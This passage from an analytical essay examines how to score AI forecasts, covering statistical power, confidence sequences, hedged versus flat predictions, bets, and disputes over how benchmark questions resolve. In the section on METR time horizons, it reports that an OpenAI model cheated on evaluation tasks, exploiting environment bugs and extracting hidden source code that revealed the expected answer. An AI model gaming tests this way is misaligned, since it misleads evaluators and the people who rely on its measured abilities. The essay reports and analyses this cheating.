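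Looking at many forecasters has the same effect. If a hundred unbiased people each publish six medians, about three of them will, by luck, miss on the same side every time, and those three will attract attention. Metaculus avoided this by choosing its best team of bots on one set of questions and comparing that team with professional forecasters on another set.

Choe and Ramdas use a confidence sequence to account for repeated looks at the results. An ordinary 95% interval has a 95% chance of containing the true value at one sample size chosen in advance. A confidence sequence gives a new interval after every question, with a 95% chance that every interval contains the true average gap at that point, so the grader can check at any time and stop for any reason.

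The method works like a gambler who starts with $1 and repeatedly bets that forecaster A will score better than forecaster B, on terms that give no expected profit if A is no better on average. If A is no better, the chance that the gambler's money ever reaches $20 is at most 5%, so the grader can treat reaching $20 at any point as significant evidence that A is better. Testing in both directions raises the threshold to $40. To get an interval for the gap between the forecasters' average scores, the grader repeats the bet for every possible size of the gap and keeps the sizes not yet ruled out.

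This freedom requires more data. With the simplest formula from Choe and Ramdas, tuned for 100 questions, the interval is about 1.55 times as wide as an ordinary one that assumes the same limit on the noise. Matching the ordinary width takes about 2.4 times as many questions. Their main method narrows the interval when the scores vary less, but in their baseball data it still took roughly 10,000 games to show that the Las Vegas odds had been better than FiveThirtyEight's.

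Confidence sequences don't correct early-resolution bias, so the grader still needs to add each claim at its deadline. The method doesn't require independent outcomes, but it only measures who did better on the questions scored, under the conditions that occurred. A bullish author may therefore have a real lead in a year of fast AI progress and lose it in a slower year.

### Metaculus's professionals and bots

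Metaculus's quarterly contests between professional forecasters and AI bots show what a careful comparison can establish with about 100 questions. Metaculus published its method before it knew the results. The score for each shared question is 100 × ln(bots' probability/professionals' probability), where each probability is the one that team gave to the actual outcome. A negative average means the professionals did better.

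| Contest | Average score | 95% interval | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 | 0.036 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 | 0.079 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 | 0.001 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 | 0.00001 |

In the fourth quarter of 2024, bots answered 402 questions and ten professionals answered 122 of them. After weighting, those 122 shared questions counted as 96. Metaculus says a score of −8.9 is about what someone would get by randomly answering 30% or 70% when the true probability is always 50%. Detecting that error of 20 percentage points with 80% power would take 196 questions by the Brier formula above.

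The real contest needed slightly more questions. Its interval implies a standard deviation of about 49 points per question, so detecting a gap of 8.9 points would take about 240 weighted questions. The contest had 96, which gave it a power of only about 43%, so a non-significant result was more likely than not even if the professionals really were that much better. At the same level of noise, detecting a gap of 20 points would take only about 50 questions, which helps explain why the second quarter of 2025 was so decisive.

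As with the claims of parity on ForecastBench, a non-significant result doesn't show that the two sides are equal. One reader of Metaculus's report wrote that they at first took "not with statistical significance" to mean that bots were nearly as good as professionals, then realised that a contest with a single question could have led to the same wording. The interval is more informative because it includes a large lead for the professionals, but at most a very small one for the bots.

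These contests also show how hard it is to establish a trend. The bots seemed to fall further behind from late 2024 to mid-2025, from −8.9 to −20.0, but the difference of 11.1 points has a standard error of about 6.6 (p ≈ 0.09). All four results are consistent with a constant gap of about 15 points (95% interval about 10 to 20). The pooled results show that the professionals were better over the year, but not that their lead was growing.

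The sign test ignores how large the gaps were, and it would have missed even the professionals' lead, because four results on the same side only bring the p-value down to 0.125. By summer 2026, that lead had shrunk from 20 points to 0.26, a fall too large to blame on noise if Metaculus used the same scale throughout.

A single question can still visibly change an average score. For example, forecasters were asked whether Nvidia would be the world's most valuable company at the end of 2024. The professionals knew that it was worth about $3.6 trillion and gave a probability of 72%. The leading bot had the wrong figure, $1.2 trillion, and gave 3%. Nvidia did not finish first, so the bot gained 124 points from its mistake. At full weight, that would have raised its average over 96 questions by 1.3 points.

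Both sides in that contest seemed well calibrated, so calibration alone would not have separated them. The professionals were better at discrimination. Their average forecast was 44 percentage points higher for events that happened than for events that didn't, compared with 26 points for the bot.

Some statistical methods can also understate the uncertainty in very short records. One common method, bootstrapping, draws new samples at random from the results already seen. If a forecaster has five good scores and no bad ones, every new sample will contain only good scores. For one bot with five weighted questions, bootstrapping gave an interval from −4 to 10, whereas a standard t-test gave −115 to 130. Bootstrapping a list of AI predictions with four early hits and no misses would likewise produce only hits.

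### What records of different lengths can show

The middle columns assume independent questions that have all reached their deadlines. The calibration column considers a forecaster whose claims come true too rarely. It gives the highest true success rate that a grader could distinguish from 80% with 80% power. The comparison column gives the smallest error on 50% questions that would distinguish a forecaster from one who knows the true odds, also with 80% power. The last column shows how much information remains if the correlation between claims is 0.1.

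| Resolved questions | Split needed to show a lean | Success rate distinguishable from 80% | Error detectable in a comparison | Effective number if r = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | None is enough | 17% | None, even for someone who always says 0% or 100% | 3.6 |
| 10 | 9 to 1 | 42% | None, even for someone who always says 0% or 100% | 5.3 |
| 40 | 27 to 13 | 61% | 44 points | 8.2 |
| 100 | 61 to 39 | 68% | 28 points | 9.2 |
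| 500 | 273 to 227 | 75% | 13 points | 9.8 |

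## Whether hedging escapes accountability or makes it possible

Even 500 resolved questions can't be used to judge a forecaster who worded them so that no outcome could count against the forecast. People who distrust hedged AI predictions suspect that the percentages serve this purpose. Someone who gives a milestone a 60% chance can say "I told you it was likely" if it happens and "I gave it a 40% chance of failing" if it doesn't. Someone who says flatly that it will or won't happen has neither excuse. A long list of predictions gives the forecaster even more room. If ten independent milestones each get a 10% chance, and those odds are right, there is a 65% chance that at least one happens, and the forecaster can then present that one as a success.

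Forecasters who use percentages answer that a flat claim doesn't show how sure its author was. Two people who both say that no AI will plan a wedding this year may be 55% sure and 99% sure, yet they get equal credit if they are right. Their confidence can be scored only if they state probabilities. A list that mixes likely and unlikely claims also gives critics as much to cite as it gives the author. On a list like Cotra's, with five claims at 80% and five at 20%, there is an 89% chance that at least one 80% claim fails or one 20% claim comes true, even if the probabilities are accurate, assuming the claims are independent.

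The critics have a good case against vague words and forecasts of very rare events, but a weak one against a list of forecasts that uses ordinary percentages if somebody scores the whole list.

### Words that leave room

In March 1951, American intelligence analysts called a Soviet invasion of Yugoslavia "a serious possibility". Sherman Kent, a CIA analyst, had about a 65% chance in mind, while a State Department official had assumed something much lower. When Kent asked his colleagues what they had meant, their answers ranged from 20% to 80% (Tetlock and Gardner, Wall Street Journal, 2015). The invasion never came, but whether the forecast was a good one depends on how the phrase is read. It would earn a Brier score (lower is better) of 0.04 if read as 20%, 0.42 if read as 65%, and 0.64 if read as 80%.

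*Vague verbiage in forecasting* reports a similar spread among 1,700 people whom Andrew and Michael Mauboussin asked about the phrase "real possibility". It also quotes Tetlock's joke that he can confidently forecast that aliens "may" attack the Earth tomorrow, since he won't have been wrong if they don't.

Jessica Taylor collects AI predictions every year and grades the old ones. Of the 12 predictions about 2025 that Taylor, in *2025 in AI predictions*, graded, only one came with a probability. She marked one correct, one partly correct and the other ten false, or at least mostly or probably false. Her collection has several kinds of hedge, and some are much easier to hold people to than others:

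- Gary Marcus, a prominent AI sceptic, predicted that no single system would solve more than four of a set of ten tasks by the end of 2025. He added that he "wouldn't be shocked" if none were reliably solved. The prediction could have failed. The addition couldn't, because a person can be unshocked by either result.
- Steven Byrnes said he tends to give "probably 5 to 25 years" for the arrival of the next AI paradigm. The range is numerical but "probably" isn't. If it means 90%, an arrival in 2028 would be a bad miss, and if it means 60%, it would be unremarkable. Byrnes says openly that nobody knows the date, so the wide range seems honest, but if nothing arrives, nobody can call it wrong until about 2050.
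- Guive Assadi put the chance of US unemployment exceeding 10% for any six months in the next five years at under 30%, and said he was giving a number in order to get credit or blame. "Under 30%" could still mean 1%. A grader can deal with this by scoring it as 30%, which gives 0.09 if unemployment stays lower and 0.49 if it doesn't.
- Aidan McLau thought it likely, "p=.6", that one of OpenAI's o-series models would solve a Millennium Prize problem in 2025. None did.

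McLau's forecast scored badly, although critics say forecasts of this kind can never be wrong. He gave a 60% chance to something that did not happen, for a score of 0.36. That is worse than the 0.25 he would have got for saying 50%, and far worse than the 0.0025 for saying 5%.

Vague wording doesn't always lead to evasion. In 2023 Taylor wrote that she wouldn't be surprised if AI solved a certain word puzzle by 2025, but that something similar and easy for humans would probably remain unsolved. She could have claimed credit for the first half, but she marked her prediction false and wrote that she had underestimated progress. But readers had to rely on her honesty, whereas anyone could have worked out McLau's score.

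### The wrong side of maybe

Many readers treat a 60% forecast as a yes. Tetlock and Gardner describe a prediction market that gave a 75% chance that the Supreme Court would strike down Obamacare. The Court upheld the law, and David Leonhardt of the New York Times declared the forecast wrong, although it had given that outcome a 25% chance. Tetlock calls this error the "wrong-side-of-maybe" fallacy, according to Brogan (2022), in *Wrong-Side-of-Maybe Fallacy, Load Theory, Luxury Beliefs, & More*. The error can also give forecasters undeserved credit, since people call a 70% forecast of rain "right" whenever it rains.

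Blaming forecasters in this way encourages the vagueness that critics complain about. If a failed 60% forecast damages a forecaster's reputation as much as a failed 95% one, it is safer to say "could well happen". In *Edge Master Class 2015*, Tetlock (2015) says that high-status pundits are skilled at appearing to make bold predictions without doing so. They describe a vivid outcome but omit its conditions, date and likelihood. He concedes that this may be rational for people who want to keep their followers and know that the world will surprise them.

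A single result still carries some information. Suppose one forecaster gave the Court a 75% chance of striking down the law, another gave it 40%, and the Court upheld the law. The second forecaster had given that outcome a 60% chance, 2.4 times the first forecaster's 25%. That is too little evidence to call the 75% forecast wrong, but a reader who started with no preference should now lean towards the second forecaster.

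### How audiences treat hedged advice

Psychologists have tested whether hedging protects a reputation. In Gaertig and Simmons (2018), *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?*, 4,806 people in 11 studies received advice about an uncertain event and then rated it or chose between advisers. They preferred confident advisers to advisers who said they were "not sure". But they didn't rate advisers lower for giving a range or a numerical probability, and when they had to choose, they tended to pick the uncertain advice. According to Chicago Booth's *Why Uncertain Advice Might Be Better Than Overconfidence*, however, people disliked it when an adviser who seemed confident added "probably".

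Later experiments tested whether people act on such advice. *Are People More or Less Likely to Follow Advice* (Gaertig and Simmons, 2023) reports 12 studies with 17,615 people, who mostly predicted sports results for a small bonus. In a typical study, some participants saw only a statistical model's best guess, such as 45 total points in a football game. Others also saw that the model gave a 75% chance of a total between 30 and 60. In all but one study, people who saw the interval were more likely to use the model's guess in place of their own, although some of the differences were not statistically significant.

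*The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* describes experiments in which telling people that a figure was uncertain, without saying by how much, reduced their trust in it more than giving a numerical range did.

The critics are mainly suspicious of what happens when a forecast goes badly. In *When Unlikely Outcomes Occur*, Jenkins, Harris and Lark told 291 people about a volcanologist who had forecast how far lava would flow. Some read that it was "unlikely" to reach 3.5 kilometres, some read that the likelihood was 20%, and some read both. Then they all learned that the lava had gone further. The expert lost credibility in every version, but lost most with the word alone and least with the number alone. So a number does protect a forecaster's credibility better than a word, and arguably it should, because events with a 20% chance happen one time in five.

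However, hedging with a word can damage a forecaster's credibility more than giving a number. Collins and Mandel (2019), in *Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers*, asked 258 people to imagine acting on a financial adviser's forecast. When a stock rose, an adviser who had called the rise "unlikely" lost more credibility than one who had given it a 20% chance. When the stock fell, as both had thought more probable, the adviser who had said "unlikely" got more credit. For likely events, the choice between a word and a number made no difference. Collins and Mandel think "unlikely" sounds like advice not to buy, while "a 20% chance" draws attention to the possible gain.

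These experiments mostly concern a single forecast from a stranger about sport or an invented situation, so they may not apply to an AI forecaster that readers have followed for years. *Dimensions of uncertainty communication*, a review of such research, notes that people take confidence as a sign of expertise, but that confidence backfires once they can see how accurate the adviser was. Readers' trust may therefore depend more on published scores than on wording.

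### What an empty hedge costs

As shown earlier, an honest probability gets the best expected Brier score. The table adds a timid forecast and the log score. It assumes a forecaster who can pick the right side of a yes-or-no question 80% of the time.

| Probability published for the favoured side | Expected Brier score | Expected log score |
|---|---|---|
| 100% (a flat yes or no) | 0.20 | Minus infinity |
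| 80% (honest) | 0.16 | −0.50 |
| 60% (timid) | 0.20 | −0.59 |
| 50% (empty) | 0.25 | −0.69 |

When 80% of a set of predictions come true, giving each one a 60% chance earns the same average Brier score as stating each one with certainty, because 60% and 100% are both 20 points from the true rate. Saying 50% every time scores worse than either. The critics are therefore right that flat predictions with a decent record beat an uninformative hedge, but saying 80% each time scores better than both.

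Luck can hide these differences on a short list. Someone who says 50% every time has a 12% chance of beating the honest forecaster over ten independent claims and a 3% chance over twenty. For the timid forecaster, the chances are 12% and about 9%. By the formula for comparing two forecasters, it would take about 126 claims to show convincingly that 80% was better than 60%.

Somebody also has to score the predictions. An author who publishes percentages every January and never revisits them escapes accountability about as well as a pundit who makes vague predictions, even though readers could work out the score themselves.

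### When a rare milestone doesn't happen

Hedging is hardest to penalise when the stated probability is very low. Suppose one author gives an AI milestone a 10% chance of happening this year and a rival gives it 1%. If it doesn't happen, the author had given that outcome 90% and the rival 99%, so the result favours the rival by only 1.1 to one (0.99/0.90).

Evidence from independent claims multiplies, so the number of failures needed to favour the rival by ten to one is

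ln 10 / ln 1.1 ≈ 24.

Even then, if the 10% forecasts were right all along, there would be an 8% chance of 24 failures in a row. A single success, however, favours the author who said 10% over one who said 1% by ten to one (0.10/0.01). An author who predicts drastic events at 10% can therefore be wrong for a long time, lose little credibility, and recover all of it with one success.

Someone who gives 1% to an event that then happens has made a larger error than someone who gave it a higher probability. But a few years without the event aren't enough for readers to decide between the two forecasts. An author can't settle this sooner by listing 24 extreme AI milestones for the same year, because their outcomes would be correlated.

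The problem gets much worse as the probabilities shrink. Cotra gave a 0.5% chance to an unrecoverable loss of control over AI in 2026. It would take about 510 independent years without such an event for the evidence to favour a rival forecast of 0.05% by ten to one. For forecasts like this, the critics are right that only the event itself will embarrass the forecaster.

The best remedy is to publish odds on the steps that must come first. Suppose a milestone can arrive only after some precursor, such as AI doing most of a company's research. The author gives the precursor a 40% chance, and a 25% chance that the milestone follows in the same year, so the milestone's overall chance is 10%. The rival agrees about the 25% but gives the precursor only 4%, so the overall chance is 1%. If the precursor doesn't appear, the result favours the rival by 0.96/0.60, or 1.6 to one, and five such failures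 are enough for ten to one. The two still differ tenfold on the milestone, but readers can find out who is right much sooner by checking the precursor.

### Calibration without knowledge

A hedger can also score well on calibration without knowing anything about the events being forecast. In *Asymptotic Calibration* (1998), Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra proved that this is possible for someone who makes a long series of yes-or-no forecasts and learns each outcome before giving the next probability. The result holds for any sequence of events, even one chosen by an opponent who knows the forecaster's method.

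The method requires the forecaster to pick some of the numbers at random and the opponent to fix the outcome without seeing the pick. If the opponent could predict each forecast, they could make the event happen whenever the forecast was below 50% and prevent it otherwise, so the forecasts would always be badly off.

Foster later gave a simpler proof. Roughly, the forecaster uses only 0%, 10%, 20% and so on to 100%, and records how often the event happened after each number. If some number's record is about right, or the forecaster hasn't used that number yet, the forecaster uses it. Otherwise every number has been too low or too high. Since 0% can't be too high and 100% can't be too low, some number that has been too low must be next to a higher one that has been too high. For example, events given 40% may have happened too often and events given 50% too rarely.

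The forecaster picks 40% or 50% at random. If the event happens, picking 40% makes the record at 40% worse, while picking 50% makes the record at 50% better. If it doesn't happen, the effects are reversed. The forecaster sets the odds of each pick so that the expected harm and benefit cancel out. No record can then drift far, and in the long run every regularly used number matches how often the events happen, to within about the spacing of the scale.

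An author who publishes thirty AI claims in January can't use this method, because they don't learn any outcomes between one claim and the next. They could still get perfect calibration by giving every claim and its opposite a 50% chance, the same trick that passes consistency checks.

Comparing forecasters on the same questions exposes both methods. Someone who only balances past records has no discrimination, so a forecaster who has some will get a better Brier score, as Ben did against Anna. Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein supported this reply with a theorem in *Comparative Testing of Experts* (2008). They imagined two forecasters, one of whom knows the true probabilities, and a test that favours whoever gave more probability to what happened. No single strategy lets the uninformed forecaster beat this test under every possible set of true probabilities. But the test only ranks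 the two. If neither knows much about AI, it will still pick the one who knows slightly more, so beating a weak rival doesn't show that a forecaster knows much.

### A record of flat claims

The State of AI Report shows how much a reader can learn from predictions without percentages. Since 2018 it has graded 69 of them, with 33 hits, 13 partials and 23 misses. It gives its success rate as 48%, or 57% if a partial counts as half a hit.

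Treating each claim as a 100% forecast and leaving out the partials gives a Brier score of 23/56, or 0.41, much worse than the 0.25 from giving every claim a 50% chance. This scoring is unfair because the State of AI Report never claimed to be certain. It argues that a coin flip is the wrong comparison, since most of its predictions concern specific events that usually don't happen. That defence is reasonable, but nobody can check it without knowing how likely each event seemed at the time. Getting 33 hits out of 56 would be excellent if the typical claim had a 30% chance, but poor if it had an 80% chance.

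The predictions clearly varied in difficulty. One correct prediction was that no self-driving car company would drive more than 15 million miles in 2019, a year in which Waymo drove 1.45 million. Another was that challengers would not meaningfully weaken Nvidia's market position. Readers also disagreed about how bold the predictions for 2026 were. *The Year AI Went Industrial*, a review of the 2025 edition, found that most of them seemed like "matters of course". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz called them aggressive and gave his own odds on nine of the ten. The table lists his odds beside the grades in the State of AI Report.

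| Prediction for 2026, shortened | Mowshowitz's first odds | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| AI agents make over 5% of a major retailer's online sales, and agent advertising reaches $5 billion | 25% | Miss |
| A major lab returns to open-sourcing frontier models to win over the US administration | 15% | Hit |
| AI agents make a meaningful scientific discovery from start to finish | 35% | Partial |
| A deepfake or AI-agent attack triggers a NATO or UN emergency debate | 12% | Partial |
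| A real-time generative game is the year's most-watched on Twitch | 5% | Miss |
| "AI neutrality" becomes a foreign policy doctrine | None given | Miss |
| A film made with AI wins major praise and sparks a backlash | 80% | Partial |
| A Chinese lab leads a major leaderboard | 55% | Hit |
| Opposition to data centres sways some US elections | 15% | Partial |
| Trump issues an unconstitutional order banning state AI laws | 25% | Partial |

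Mowshowitz's odds add up to about 2.7 expected hits out of nine. Two of those nine were hits, or 4.5 with half credit for the partials. The overall record of two out of ten is close to what a well-informed reader expected, though it looks terrible by itself. The comparison is rough, partly because the published scorecard requires the Supreme Court to find Trump's order unconstitutional, and the version he judged did not.

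Readers can also score his odds, which they can't do with the original claims. On the four predictions with a clear hit or miss, his average Brier score is 0.25, no better than saying 50% each time. Most of that score comes from the open-source prediction. He had counted at most five labs as "major", while the State of AI Report marked its prediction as a hit partly because of models from Poolside and Nvidia. If that prediction were counted as a miss, his average would be 0.07.

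Half of the State of AI Report's latest ten grades are "partial", meaning the prediction was right in direction but failed a specific condition, such as the size of an event or the company involved. A partial grade in effect adds a hedge after the outcome is known, whereas McLau had to choose his 60% beforehand.

Forecasters can also boast about successes from flat lists. The State of AI Report presents a selection of its successful predictions, including the backlash against data centres, which it had graded only partial. To its credit, it discloses that grade in the selection, and it publishes every prediction with its original wording, its grade and a reason.

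### A scenario and its caveats

The team behind *AI 2027* was less certain than its format suggests. The scenario tells a single detailed story with a year in the title, so it looks less hedged than any list of percentages. *Introducing AI 2027*, a post on Astral Codex Ten, explained at the time that Daniel Kokotajlo's median for the intelligence explosion had already moved from 2027 to 2028, and that other team members had medians later in the 2020s or in the early 2030s. The team kept 2027 because it was still Kokotajlo's most likely year and changing it would have been annoying. The post suggested reading the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", which implies roughly a 20% chance of things going that fast or faster.

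A critic can fairly say that the title attracts attention while the caveat protects the authors from blame. In the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, Lifland says that more people fixed on the year than the team had expected, and that some were annoyed to learn it wasn't the median. But the authors published the caveat with the scenario, not after a prediction had failed. They also wrote two endings, partly because they worried that a single one would make them seem too confident.

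Lifland describes a trade-off in which adding detail makes a claim less likely to be true but gives other people something to argue with. Ten independent details with an 80% chance each have only an 11% chance of all being right. Choosing the most likely event at every step doesn't solve this. In Lifland's example, some drastic event has a 3% chance each month, so a story that always takes the likelier option never includes one, even though there is a 52% chance that at least one occurs over two years. The authors therefore include some unlikely events on purpose, and Lifland accepts that this gives critics more to criticize.

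Counting the wrong details in such a story isn't a sensible way to score it. The implied 20% for its overall speed is easier to judge, and would have been easier still if it had appeared beside the title.

### Bets

A bet makes being wrong cost money. In *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher who used to work at OpenAI, agreed on ten tasks and a panel of judges. If AI can do at least eight of the tasks by the end of 2027, Brundage wins and Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity Brundage chooses. Otherwise, Brundage gives $20,000 to a charity Marcus chooses.

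If both care only about the money, Brundage should accept these terms only if he thinks his chance of winning is at least 91% (20,000/22,000). Marcus should accept them if he thinks his chance is anything above 9%, so his acceptance is weak evidence of how confident he is. Marcus and Brundage added a note that the odds reflect Brundage's strong confidence and don't indicate any lack of confidence on Marcus's part. A bet therefore sets a limit on each person's belief, sometimes a very loose one.

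In a January 2025 copy of Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage*, 54 forecasters gave Marcus an 83% chance of winning, while Brundage's implied estimate of his own chance was 91%. Because these forecasts disagree so strongly, the result will provide more evidence than many failed milestones. A Marcus win would favour the crowd's forecast over Brundage's by about nine to one, and a Brundage win would favour Brundage's by about five to one.

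Bets can also replace vague talk about a bubble. In Taylor's collection, François Chollet responds to the suggestion that the AI bubble would burst in 2026 by saying that what can't go on forever eventually stops. In *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash*, Remmelt and Marcus (a different Marcus) staked $5,000 against $25,000 on a crash by the end of 2026, which implies a probability of about 17%. They defined a crash as meeting at least two of three conditions, including annual revenue below $1.6 billion at OpenAI in 2025 or 2026. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $20 billion by the end of 2025, so the bet covers only an almost total collapse. It is easy to settle, but AI investment could fall severely without meeting its conditions.

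### Holding a hedger to the numbers

Authors who want their hedged predictions to be scored can replace each hedging word with a probability, or keep the word and put the number first, as in "20% (unlikely)". Jenkins and colleagues report that people often read "unlikely" as close to impossible, even with a number after it, but putting the number first nearly removes this effect. American intelligence guidelines also tie words to ranges, such as 5% to 20% for "very unlikely" (Wintle, Fraser and colleagues, 2019, *Verbal probabilities*). A range that wide is too imprecise for scoring, so the author should name one number within it.

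Each claim also needs a second number for comparison, such as a market price or a known rival's forecast from the same day. Mowshowitz wrote down his odds before he opened prediction markets on the same claims, so that the markets wouldn't influence him. He then published his revisions separately, so readers could see where he disagreed with other people and where he had followed them.

The list should stay fixed, and on a set date in January the author or someone else should score every claim that has come due. Comparing the result with the score for always saying 50% would show whether the hedges contained any information. Whenever the author mentions a correct prediction from the list, they should also give the score for the whole list.

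## Who decides what counts as resolved

Before anyone can score a list in January, someone has to decide which claims came true. This is often hard for AI claims because the organisations that run the tests revise, correct or abandon them while forecasts are still open.

### One model, three time horizons

Checking Cotra's median of 24 hours for METR's longest 50% time horizon of 2026 would be easy if METR produced one figure for each model, but METR (2026) got three when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June. It detected more cheating by this model than by any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. METR defines cheating as exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a method that the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

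| How METR counts cheating attempts | Estimated horizon | 95% interval | Cotra's 24 hours would be |
|---|---|---|---|
| As failures (its standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | Too high |
| Not at all | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | Too low |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | None given | Too low |

The last column assumes that this model holds the record at the end of the year. The choice of rule also affects whether Cotra was right to raise her guess from 24 hours in January to more than 100 hours in March. If cheating counts as failure, even 100 hours is almost nine times the measured value, while 24 hours is only about twice that value. If METR discards the cheating attempts, 100 hours is much closer to the measured value than 24 hours is.

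The standard rule is the most defensible, because METR had it in place before the test and a model that copies an answer hasn't done the task. It may understate the model's ability, since a model that cheats on a task might have been able to solve it honestly. Discarding the cheating attempts left METR with no data on several informative long tasks. METR considered none of the three figures robust, and both of its intervals include 24 hours.

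Another model may hold the record anyway. The Decoder reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had earlier reached "at least 16 hours", which doesn't settle whether it passed 24. Since May, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* has carried a warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the existing tasks. According to the same page, it is not a complete record of the most capable models, and Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 are among those without a figure. A test typically takes at least one to two weeks, so a model released in late December could miss the deadline however capable it is.

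### Changes to the measure during the year

About two weeks after Cotra published her list, METR (2026) switched to a larger set of tasks. Its estimates rose by 55% for GPT-5 and 11% for Claude Opus 4.5, and fell by 35% and 57% for two versions of GPT-4, although none of these models had changed. The Opus 4.5 estimate, which Cotra had used as her starting point, went from 4 hours 49 minutes to about 5 hours 20 minutes.

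In March, METR (2026) explained that correcting a statistical mistake had cut the figures for recent models by up to 20%. A 20% cut would lower a 28-hour reading to 22.4 hours and reverse a ruling on whether the 24-hour median had been passed. METR added that its results were becoming more sensitive to statistical choices as models got closer to solving all its tasks.

METR then released new results on 20 November, less than six weeks before Cotra's deadline, in a post titled *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The update added much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some of these tasks need a human judge. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful.

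Anyone resolving Cotra's median forecast in January should start with this update. She forecast what METR would report, which is a reason to accept a figure based on the new tasks. A forecaster who had extended the trend on the old tasks could fairly object that the new figure measures something else.

Other analysts get different time horizons from METR's data. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recomputed them for 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time a task takes humans. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Fithian's estimates also did better under proper scoring rules, so the official figure may not be the most accurate one.

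The human times are uncertain too. ErnestScribbler's *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026) shows that a systematic error as large as the usual spread between people would shift every horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A reading of 24 hours could then mean about 10 to 55 hours. The doubling time, however, changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. Forecasts of the horizon's growth rate are therefore probably easier to judge than forecasts of its level, provided that METR measures the start and the end with the same tasks. But ErnestScribbler couldn't test whether more skilled people attempted the harder tasks, which could distort the growth rate as well.

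### Benchmarks with two answers

Benchmark scores can also depend on the software around a model. In September 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation published two results for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles that people can solve in full. The model scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard software and 99.9% with a version that used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's working context. If an author had given a 20% chance that some AI would pass 90% this year, the Brier score for that claim would be 0.04 using the first result and 0.64 using the second.

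The foundation treats 62.7% as the like-for-like figure, so it is better for comparing models. The higher figure seems more relevant to a claim about the best performance anyone can get from an AI.

SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether models can fix real software bugs, sometimes rejects correct solutions. OpenAI audited 138 of its 500 problems, chosen because models often failed them, and reported in February 2026 that at least 59.4% had faulty tests of this kind, or about 82 problems (16% of the benchmark). It also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training, which would tend to raise their scores. OpenAI concluded that the benchmark no longer measured coding ability well.

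Many people had already forecast the benchmark score. The median forecaster in the AI Digest's survey for 2025, which Cotra entered, expected 88%, and the best score was 80.9%. Epoch AI doubted that flawed questions had held scores down to about 80%, because analyses put the error rate at 5% to 10% and because 87% of the problems had been solved by at least one model. The audit weakens the first reason but not the second. The resolution should stand because the survey asked about the published score, but the miss is weaker evidence that forecasters overestimated AI's ability to write software.

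Epoch AI's own FrontierMath benchmark also changed. A corrected version released in June 2026 addressed errors in 42% of the problems, and its hardest tier now has 43 problems instead of 50. GPT-6 Astra later scored 97.6% on that tier, or about 42 problems, which would have been 84% of the original 50. A January claim that AI would reach 90% is therefore true on the corrected set, but false if a grader counts the seven missing problems as failures. The corrected set is the better basis for grading because a faulty problem doesn't test the model or the forecaster.

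### Disputed rulings in the 2025 survey

Several other rulings in the AI Digest survey could have gone differently. RE-Bench is a set of open-ended machine-learning problems on which a score of 1 matches human experts. The official result was 1.13, just above the median forecast of 1.1, but it covered only five of the seven problems. If the same model had scored 1 on the other two, its average would have been (5 × 1.13 + 2)/7 = 1.09, just below the median. Epoch AI also thinks newer models might have scored higher if someone had tested them.

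After Epoch AI published its review, the result on OSWorld, a test of simple computer tasks, rose from 66.3% to 72.6%. This doubled its distance from the median forecast of 60%. The review now gives the new figure in its main table and the old one in its appendix, so two careful readers could record different outcomes.

Revisions can also erase the original figure. Paleka and colleagues mention that Enron restated its 1998–2001 earnings in 2002, and that many databases no longer show what it first reported. Anyone making a claim about a published number should therefore specify the date on which the judge will read it.

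The survey misled Cotra by giving too low a starting figure for AI companies' revenue, because it used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024 instead of December. This helps explain why other forecasters also guessed too low, but it doesn't change the outcome, so their scores should stand. Even tripling the corrected figure would have given only $19.2 billion, far below the actual total of about $30 billion.

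### When annulment biases a record

The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its risk rating for AI persuasion from medium to high. In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from its risk framework, and the organisers annulled the question. The median forecast of 40% would have scored 0.16 if the question had resolved no and 0.36 if it had resolved yes.

Annulling a question doesn't harm a record if the reason for it is unrelated to the answer. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) gives a case in which a US government shutdown halted collection of the necessary data. That probably favoured neither side.

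Leaving out claims distorts the score when a claim's likely outcome affects whether it is left out. Suppose an author makes twenty claims, each giving a 50% chance that a particular AI model will receive a high-risk rating if its maker releases it. Ten of the models would get that rating, but the makers hold back five of those ten because of the risk. Those five claims are dropped, and only five of the remaining 15 come true. The author's forecast was right across all twenty models, but it looks too pessimistic about their safety.

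That author would have scored better by saying 33%. Annulled claims don't affect the score, so a proper scoring rule rewards forecasters for giving the probability that a claim comes true if it isn't annulled. Readers who want to know how dangerous the models are could easily misread that number. In the persuasion case, OpenAI controlled both the rating and whether to keep issuing one. There is no sign that it dropped the category to avoid a high rating, but a forecaster in 2024 could not have ruled that out.

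### How wrong rulings distort the score

Suppose a judge gets a share w of rulings wrong, in both directions equally. A claim with a true probability p then enters the record as a success with probability

p(1 − w) + (1 − p)w.

Under the Brier score, this is now the best number to publish. The table shows the effect if 5% of rulings are wrong.

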